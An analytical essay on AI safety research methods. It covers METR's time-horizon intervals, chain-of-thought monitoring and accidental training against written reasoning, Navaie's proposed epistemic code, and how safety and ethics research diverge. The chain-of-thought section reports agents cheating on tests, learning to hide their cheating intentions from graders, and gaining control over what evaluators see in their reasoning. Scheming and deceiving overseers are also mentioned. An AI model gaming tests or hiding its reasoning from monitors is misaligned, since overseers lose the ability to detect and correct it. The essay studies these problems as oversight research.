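METR publishes uncertainty intervals with its best-known measurement, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written partly in answer to critics, insists that these intervals are meant to be taken seriously and admits that its author has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

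Outsiders complained about the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially. This overlap is a weaker objection than it seems, because both models attempted tasks from the same collection. If those tasks happen to be easy, both horizons rise, and the comparison may still be sound.

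In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

A few weeks later, METR corrected a mistake that its intervals had not revealed. For each model, it fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length t:

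p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For example, a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. If β is 1, the chances are 92% and 33%.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on β², which made every curve too shallow. This affected strong models most, because they succeed at most of METR's tasks. Their horizons lie near the length of the longest tasks, where few tasks constrain the curve, and a curve that is too shallow reaches 50% at too long a task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The intervals around the original estimates did not reflect the error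 because METR had produced them with the same faulty calculation.

The author, Alexander Barry, also tested other choices in the analysis, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when he counted only METR's private tasks, and to 9 hours when he changed the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The second change lowered the horizon even though it made the model strictly better, because the curve could be steeper once it no longer had to allow for those early failures.

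The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Barry calculates that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest of a set of uncertain estimates are likely to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although he stresses how unsure he is.

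It isn't clear who prompted the March correction, which the update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions without naming anyone. Shortly before, an outside statistical analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, had criticised other parts of the method. It found, for example, that tasks which take people equally long can differ enormously in difficulty for AI, whereas METR treated them as equally hard. In reply, Barry, who describes himself as a statistician who does some work with METR, said that he had recently built a similar model. So people working with METR were already re-examining the calculation. Outside criticism may have encouraged them, but there is no direct evidence that it led to the correction.

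No rule required METR to publish intervals or correct its figures. But its software produces an interval for every model, so nobody has to remember why one is needed. METR also publishes the code and data, which let outsiders check its work. However, a mistaken penalty in the software affected every model's result until METR removed it.

In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview the same day, so the immediate reason was probably that the model was too capable for the tasks to measure reliably.

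More tasks would narrow the intervals but would not establish that the horizon measures something important. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the people who set the human times as a small, biased sample. Barry thinks the selection of tasks and the use of human time to measure difficulty are larger sources of uncertainty than the choices he tested. An interval can show how much the result varies between selections of tasks from the same collection, but not whether the collection as a whole resembles real work.

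### Training on written reasoning

Evaluators read a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for signs of cheating or deception. During training, another model often grades the work. If the grader sees the reasoning and penalizes the model for writing "I'll make the test pass without fixing the bug", the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without writing down its plan. This is an argument for hiding the reasoning from the grader.

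In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers reported that their agents found more complex ways to cheat as the company scaled up training, and that reading the agents' reasoning was a promising way to catch them. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it eventually learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect this kind of monitoring.

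By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both described training on written reasoning as an error. Such training was riskier for OpenAI, because the monitoring it expanded in August relies partly on written reasoning.

Both companies had broken the norm by accident. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research lists three cases at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A miscommunication exposed reasoning during the training of Claude Opus 4, and a technical error did so in a small number of episodes for Opus 4.6. A second error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood thinks Anthropic should have reworked its procedures after noticing the smaller error in Opus 4.6.

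OpenAI discovered its own cases when it built an automatic detector for such training and scanned earlier runs with it. It then investigated whether the models' reasoning had become less informative, and sent a draft of its findings to Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had found no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and its general measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour had stayed fairly constant.

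Redwood mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but described how the evidence could fail to show it. The faulty grader was involved in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered its score each time. In a million episodes, 15,000 would involve the grader, and only 15 of those would contain the remark. The model might learn to leave out such remarks without any change in the general measure. Whether so few cases could have that effect depends partly on how much training OpenAI did, which it keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood put the chance that the training had taught models to suppress signs of this kind at perhaps 3%.

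The review changed what OpenAI reported. Redwood had struggled to judge important claims in the draft because information was missing, and OpenAI staff then voluntarily added answers to Redwood's main questions.

These cases support the rules view, with a qualification. A methodological argument became a norm at two leading companies within about a year, far faster than statistical reform in psychology. But staff at both companies broke the norm after accepting it, so agreement alone did not ensure compliance. OpenAI's detection system makes breaches visible, much as a public registry does for clinical trials.

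A developer could also follow the rule perfectly and still end up with a model whose reasoning is uninformative. Redwood warns that a new model may learn such reasoning from an older model's outputs, and that grading only the final answers can also change the reasoning. METR trained four models on a few examples of following instructions about how to write their reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' average rate of following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it suggests that a little training can give models more control over what evaluators see. Redwood therefore thinks companies and campaigners should not focus too much on this one rule.

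### Navaie's code and the NeurIPS checklist

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility programme that included a checklist for authors and a policy encouraging them to submit their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who organised the programme, reported that about three quarters of accepted papers came with code that year, compared with about half the year before. The increase is not due to the checklist alone, because the code policy began at the same time and sharing code was already becoming more common.

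The checklist seems to have had less effect on the reporting of error bars. Since 2021 NeurIPS has asked authors whether they report them, but they may answer "no" if they give a reason. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, most of them recent, used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test. NeurIPS was one of six conferences in that sample, so this figure doesn't isolate the checklist's effect. Still, because the checklist accepts "no", it resembles Loftus's encouragement at *Memory & Cognition* more than Rothman's orders.

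In July 2026, Navaie proposed eight stricter principles for the field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that ordinary AI researchers try to show what a system can do, usually on average, while safety researchers have to show what it will not do, even in rare cases and under attack. The principles include registering plans in advance, reporting failed experiments, having an independent team try to break important results, and keeping a list of known uncertainties.

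The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone with an early idea only has to label conjectures, note the uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A company that uses a result to justify releasing a model has to follow all eight principles. It may withhold dangerous details, but a committee that includes an independent reviewer must record the reason and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

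Navaie tried out part of the scheme on ten alignment papers. None cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. Nine had a substantive discussion of remaining risks or uncertainties, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the standard for openness. The principal investigator alone coded all ten papers, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed.

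Finding zero cases in a sample of only ten papers leaves a 95% interval of 0 to 27.8%, because the method Navaie used gives an upper limit of 3.84 / (n + 3.84) for zero cases in n papers. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. That is probably right, but the measure undercounts replications, because other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, when the original paper can no longer cite them. A full study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way. If it also finds no cases in 30 papers, the upper limit will be about 11%.

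Navaie also scored eight well-known alignment papers from 0 to 2 against each of the code's principles. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed with Navaie in 83% of cases. All eight scored zero for the structured treatment of uncertainty that the code requires. Together with the pilot, this suggests that alignment researchers usually admit uncertainty in words but seldom work out how much it should weaken their claims. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero, but in the paper's own table, three of the four groups of papers averaged between 0.75 and 1.

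Researchers could follow such a code in form only. A team might list only harmless uncertainties, or hire a friendly group to challenge its result. Public health researchers similarly printed confidence intervals that they never discussed, and a confidence interval is much easier to check than a list of uncertainties.

Navaie accepts that this could happen and proposes seven safeguards. Conferences and funders would check randomly chosen papers to see whether the promised data and code exist and work. A lottery would decide which important claims an outside team tries to reproduce, so a laboratory could not offer only its safest results. Authors would publish digital fingerprints of their files to reveal any later changes, and keep a public page where anyone could report errors. The other three safeguards concern records of what authors withhold, the minimum contents of reports on attacks,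 and disclosure of any access that outsiders lack.

If a conference checked 10% of its papers, a laboratory that submitted one paper with hollow documentation would have a 90% chance of escaping a check, while a laboratory that submitted 20 would have only a 12% chance of escaping every check. The safeguards therefore work best against organisations that publish a lot, especially when an inspector can verify the problem, such as code that doesn't run or an empty list of uncertainties. It would be harder to tell whether researchers took a completed list seriously. Navaie concedes that organisations with enough money may still produce convincing but hollow documents, and claims only that the safeguards would make this riskier and more expensive.

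Navaie also recognises that a laboratory which adopts the code alone would take on extra work that its competitors avoid. Conferences could solve this by requiring accepted papers to follow parts of the code. But developers publish their system cards themselves, so conferences have no power over many of the most important claims. Regulators could require similar evidence before a release, and funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. Navaie proposes a trial comparing researchers who work under the code with others who work under existing norms. Until such a trial is run, Navaie regards the code's benefits as undemonstrated.

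## Where the four views part and how to test them

Navaie's proposed trial would show how one set of rules affects research. The four views differ on whether researchers who take opposite sides in a debate already do different work, and on what led them to do that work, but the trial would not answer either question.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Among people who study harm from AI, the widest difference in commitments is probably between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly try to anticipate dangers from more capable systems, while ethics researchers mostly study injustice and other harms that present systems cause. The border between the two fields is also disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simple definition that any project which aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety, and argues that it conflicts with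 the way many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 looked for common problems, and 32 were confrontational.

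Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't establish that. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and someone writing about the accuracy of sparse autoencoders has little reason to mention discrimination in hiring. The result is good evidence that most papers keep to their own subject, but weaker evidence about whether researchers reject the other field's methods. The study also found that both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

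Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords to sort 6,442 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. Chains of up to five co-authorship steps linked 16.9% of the pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the labels.

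The 83.1% figure seems to leave out every author whose papers used keywords from both fields, a group that made up 51% of authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. If the mixed authors are left out, then for every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, there were about 36 between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher and about 77 between two ethics researchers. Collaborations within a field would then be 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, which matches the reported figure exactly.

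The divide is therefore clear among specialists, but about half of the more established authors are not specialists by this measure. The measure counts authors as mixed readily, since an author with twenty safety papers is mixed if a single paper uses a term from the ethics list.

Even a complete separation would not show that researchers' commitments cause the difference in their work. An ethics researcher in a law school and an interpretability researcher at Anthropic differ in their training, equipment and employer as well as their beliefs. The two studies compare papers, and researchers rarely explain in a paper why they chose one method over another.

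### Preference, time and money

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers about one choice of method, whether to collect data from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of those surveyed, 32 did technical work such as training, testing or interpreting models, 26 worked in sociotechnical fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy.

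Researchers of every kind said they would value doing more studies of people than they were doing. Sociotechnical researchers ran such studies much more often than technical researchers and considered them more relevant to their own work.

The survey then described four risks: programmers losing their skills, small languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. For each risk, participants rated the usefulness of methods that involve people, such as trying out a feature with users, and methods that do not, such as building a benchmark. For a serious present risk, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods that involve people 0.74 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also rated them higher, by 0.42 points, although they seldom use them.

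The kind of risk mattered about as much as the researcher's discipline. The preference for studying people shrank by 0.33 points when the risk was in the future, so for a serious future risk the model predicts almost no preference among technical researchers (0.42 − 0.33 = 0.09). Someone who works on extinction may favour benchmarks because there are no victims to interview yet, whatever she thinks of interviews in general. But each combination of seriousness and timing had only one scenario, so the particular methods on the list could explain some of the difference.

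Participants also rated how much different obstacles had affected their ability to study people, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a very large effect). Lack of time had the highest rating, at 2.6. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in the effect of time, money or access to participants.

| Obstacle | All | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
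| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Uncertainty about how to do such studies | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Doubts about whether such studies are useful or robust | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Difficulty with ethics rules | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Nearly everyone does fewer of these studies than they would like, and scarce resources are the better explanation for that. But scarcity doesn't explain well why technical researchers do fewer than sociotechnical researchers, because both groups report about the same shortages. The groups differ more in whether they know how to do such studies and whether they would rather use existing data. Both have equally mild doubts about the studies' usefulness. In this sample, training and habit therefore seem to separate the groups more than arguments about evidence do, although the technical researchers' lower ratings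 in the four scenarios suggest that opinion plays some part.

Preference and resources are also hard to separate in a single person. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another designed a $300,000 study of people but had to abandon it after losing a grant. A researcher who says she lacks time may mean that she has found a quicker way to publish. One interviewee's colleague, who ran large studies of people, wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months of work would produce a good result.

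Supervisors can override a researcher's preferences too. One doctoral student said in an interview that their supervisor cared only about improving benchmark scores and achieving human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that seemed important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. The titles of the resulting papers would probably give the wrong impression of the student's commitments.

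Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and those who agreed to an interview were probably already sympathetic to studying people. Bo and colleagues therefore think the true gap between disciplines is wider than the one they measured. The sample is also 70.9% academic, with only seven people from industry. A university researcher's lack of participants is weak evidence about OpenAI, which can observe how its own customers use ChatGPT.

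The survey also grouped people by discipline and did not record which side they took in a debate. CaML, a group that studies opinion on alignment, did poll people on disputed questions, such as whether evaluation awareness will make benchmarks useless and whether most evidence of misalignment comes from models playing a role, but it did not ask what they were working on. One respondent volunteered that worries about AI causing suffering on a vast scale mostly don't imply different actions, because hardly any alignment work addresses that danger in particular. The independence view predicts this, but it is one person's remark. The next poll could include a question about respondents' current projects, to check whether people who disagree about benchmarks do different day-to-day work.

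### Whether work towards one aim can harm another

Commitments would matter a great deal if progress towards one side's aim set back the other's. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that this happens because researchers use "alignment" for three aims: making a system do its task reliably, keeping deployed systems from creating or worsening harmful social trends, and preventing a very capable future system from pursuing its own objectives and taking control.

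Jha and colleagues' main example is hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as facts. A researcher worried about misinformation will want to reduce it, but one worried about a takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, could be better at deceiving its overseers. The second researcher would welcome fewer hallucinations only alongside specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues also mention OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than the earlier GPT-4.5, as an example of how a model can improve at mathematics while getting worse at avoiding falsehoods.

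One objection is that such conflicts are rare. Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves all three aims, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders test a model. They reply that outside testing can still go wrong if people do not say which aim they have in mind. An official worried about racial bias might receive an audit of whether the model can copy itself to other computers. Such a misdirected test is a real problem, but better communication could fix it, and it does not involve one kind of safety work undoing another.

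Jha and colleagues also concede that they have no data on how often the aims conflict. They argue that researchers need clear concepts before they can count anything, and suggest measuring how often reducing hallucination also improves the abilities a model would need for scheming. Until someone does this, the example shows only that a conflict is possible. It also doesn't show whether anyone acts on the conflict. The agenda view would gain support if researchers who fear a takeover avoided projects on hallucination more than equally skilled colleagues did. The independence view would gain support if both groups worked on whatever their laboratory assigned.

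Jha and colleagues propose separate pools of reviewers and support the proposal with what they describe as a citation analysis by Roytburg and Miller. But Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorship and deliberately left citations out. A safety researcher could draw on ethics papers every week without co-authoring one, so the study cannot show how much the two fields influence each other's work.

### How people acquire their commitments

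Suppose a survey found that people who fear an AI takeover do very different work from everyone else. They might have changed their plans after hearing an argument, or they might have joined a community where they found the argument, the job and the friends at about the same time.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community forms its judgments. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, they examined four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research itself, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who wants to act ethically and joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discusses how to do the most good. The student then takes a job building language models and in the evenings reads safety papers from the same forums.

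A methodological argument may have been part of the reason this student's work has changed completely. But the same community suggested the career, supplied the reading and, through prizes and grants, helped decide which answers would earn money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related point that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

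Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues described one community and did not study others in depth. Their research therefore shows several ways beliefs and careers could develop together, but not what the same students would have done without the forums. Physics, for example, also recruits people through teachers, reading groups and prizes. The effect of argument is hard to measure because the people most exposed to it are also the most exposed to everything else that might influence them.

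### What each view predicts about timing

Dates can help test the four views, because arguments, failures and rules do not always appear at the same time. If practice changes soon after one of them appears without the others, the range of plausible explanations is much narrower.

| View | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Practice follows its earlier trend, whatever people are arguing about | A clear change soon after an argument |
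| Agenda | New projects change after an argument, with no new result to explain it | Projects change only after a failure or a new source of money |
| Results-first | Practice changes after a failure, a striking result or a shift in incentives | Practice changes before any of these |
| Rules | Practice changes on the date of a rule and reverses when it lapses | Practice changes long before the rule, or persists without it |

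The last prediction has some support from psychology, where figures with error bars became more common under Loftus's editorship and less common after it. A reversal is especially informative because few other explanations predict one. If a practice continues after a rule ends, that is weaker evidence against the rules view than a reversal is for it, because the rule may have given people time to form a habit.

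The dates can be hard to interpret. People may prepare for a rule after it is announced but before it takes effect. Someone may make an argument in response to a failure that outsiders hear about only later. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction, it was revising its standard of evidence and collecting disappointing results in the same months, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects.

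An argument may also have no visible effect until a failure reminds people of it, as may have happened before the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A study would therefore need to compare teams that knew an argument with teams that did not, after the same failure. Suppose that 40% of the teams that knew it add a new check, and only 10% of the others do. In that case, the failure determined when teams added the check, but the argument accounts for much of how many did. If 40% of both groups add the check, the results-first view explains the change better.

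### A study that could tell them apart

A good practice to track would be the use of a comparison condition in tests of scheming, where the test is rerun without the supposed motive. Summerfield and colleagues recommended this in July 2025, in a critique that imposed no rule. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents a year later, in the summer of 2026. If a testing tool or a conference eventually requires a comparison condition, there will also be a date for a rule.

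Publication dates alone cannot show which event prompted a paper, because papers appear months after the work begins. Suppose critics publish an argument in January, a model causes an incident in May, and papers with comparison conditions become common in November. Work on a November paper may have started in February in response to the argument, or in June in response to the incident. Three kinds of dated record would help distinguish these cases.

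Project proposals show what researchers intended before they had results. Grant-makers hold many of them, including rejected ones, which are useful for telling whether argument or funding shapes practice. If applicants begin to propose comparison conditions and the funder keeps rejecting those proposals, the argument has persuaded researchers but lack of funding is holding practice back. If applicants begin to propose them only after the funder rewrites its call, funding probably prompted the change. Bo and colleagues suspect that the technical wording of some calls discourages researchers from proposing studies of people at all, so it would be best to compare applications made under the same wording.

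Code repositories record when researchers added the comparison to an experiment. A burst of additions to projects already under way in the weeks after an incident would favour the results-first view. The agenda view would gain support if the comparison appeared only in projects that began after the argument. This test works only if researchers uploaded their code as they worked. Many upload their finished code in one step when the paper comes out, so the repository shows only the date of the upload.

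Successive system cards show when a company began to report the practice. If the cards change on the date a new release form is introduced but the code does not, staff are reporting the same experiment differently. If the code changes a year before the cards, someone who studied only the cards would attribute the change to the wrong event.

The investigators should register their list of events before they look at the records, because in a busy field they could find an argument or incident shortly before almost any change. Two people, not one as in Navaie's pilot, should then classify each document without seeing its date.

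They would also need to know what each researcher believed, and papers are a poor source for that. Dung writes in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that experimental alignment papers seldom discuss the value judgments behind their measures. A paper might report that training made a model more "harmless" without saying whose idea of harm it used. None of the abstracts of Dung's example studies explicitly calls any assumption ethical or normative, though Dung admits that only a full review could establish how common this is. It would be safer to ask researchers about their views at the start and then follow their projects.

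### How many papers the study needs

Suppose that 10% of papers on scheming include a comparison condition before the argument, and that the investigators want 80% power to detect a rise to 30%, with the usual 5% threshold for significance. The average of the two shares is 20%, and the number of papers they need in each period is

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62.

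The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Detecting a rise from 10% to only 20% would require about 199 papers in each period, because halving the difference roughly triples the number needed.

With 62 papers from before and 62 from after, the investigators could show that practice changed. To link the change to the argument, they would also want a comparison group to which the argument applies less, such as papers on tests of coding ability. If the comparison group stayed at 10% throughout, they would need about 95 papers from each group in each period, or 380 altogether.

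Papers from the same team are alike, which increases the required sample again. If each team contributed five papers to a period and the correlation between a team's papers was 0.5, the investigators would have to multiply the sample by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, from 62 papers in each period to 186. Comparing each team's papers with its own earlier ones would offset part of this increase.

These numbers are large for such a narrow subject. Bean and colleagues' search found only about 36 papers on alignment benchmarks, and there are even fewer system cards. Anthropic published three cards in 60 days in the summer of 2026. At that rate, it would need more than three years to publish 62, and many would have the same sections. The cards are therefore more useful for establishing dates in a few cases than for statistics.

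A funder could get an answer sooner with an experiment. It could randomly divide applicants into four groups. The first would receive the usual call for proposals. The second would also receive a short argument for comparison conditions, and the third would instead receive, along with the call, a description of a test that had misled people because it lacked a comparison condition. Applicants in the fourth would have to include a comparison or explain why they left it out. With 62 applicants in each group, 248 in all, the funder would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in any one group compared with the first.

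The experiment would measure what applicants promise, so someone would have to check a year later what they did. It also could not fully separate the argument's influence from the influence of funding, because applicants who receive a methodological argument from a funder may reasonably take it as a hint about what the funder will pay for.

### Confidential laboratory records

AI companies hold the most important records. Their staff do much of the work on the most capable models, and outsiders cannot see the proposals managers turned down, the tests people tried and dropped, or the drafts of a system card.

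Missing records shrink the sample, and they can also make a change in what a laboratory publishes look like a change in what it does. Suppose a laboratory runs 200 tests for scheming every year, 20 of them with a comparison condition. In the first year it publishes 40 tests, four of them with a comparison. Reviewers then begin to favour comparisons, so the next year it publishes 40 tests, 12 of them with a comparison. The published share rises from 10% to 30%, the same rise that the sample calculation assumes, although the laboratory's evaluators have changed nothing. Collecting more published papers would only make the investigators more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the laboratory's testing had changed.

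Companies have understandable reasons for secrecy. A proposal may describe an unreleased model or a way to break its safeguards. If a model later caused harm, an e-mail in which an evaluator doubted a test could embarrass the company or appear in a lawsuit. Researchers who expect strangers to read their early ideas may also stop writing them down, which would make the record less useful.

An independent auditor could read the files inside the company and publish only totals, such as the number of proposals in each quarter and the share that planned a comparison condition. This would keep individual tests confidential. The auditor would need to see everything, including abandoned projects, because otherwise the company could choose a flattering sample. Staff might also add comparison conditions just because they knew somebody was counting them, so the auditor should start with records from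 years when nobody expected the count.
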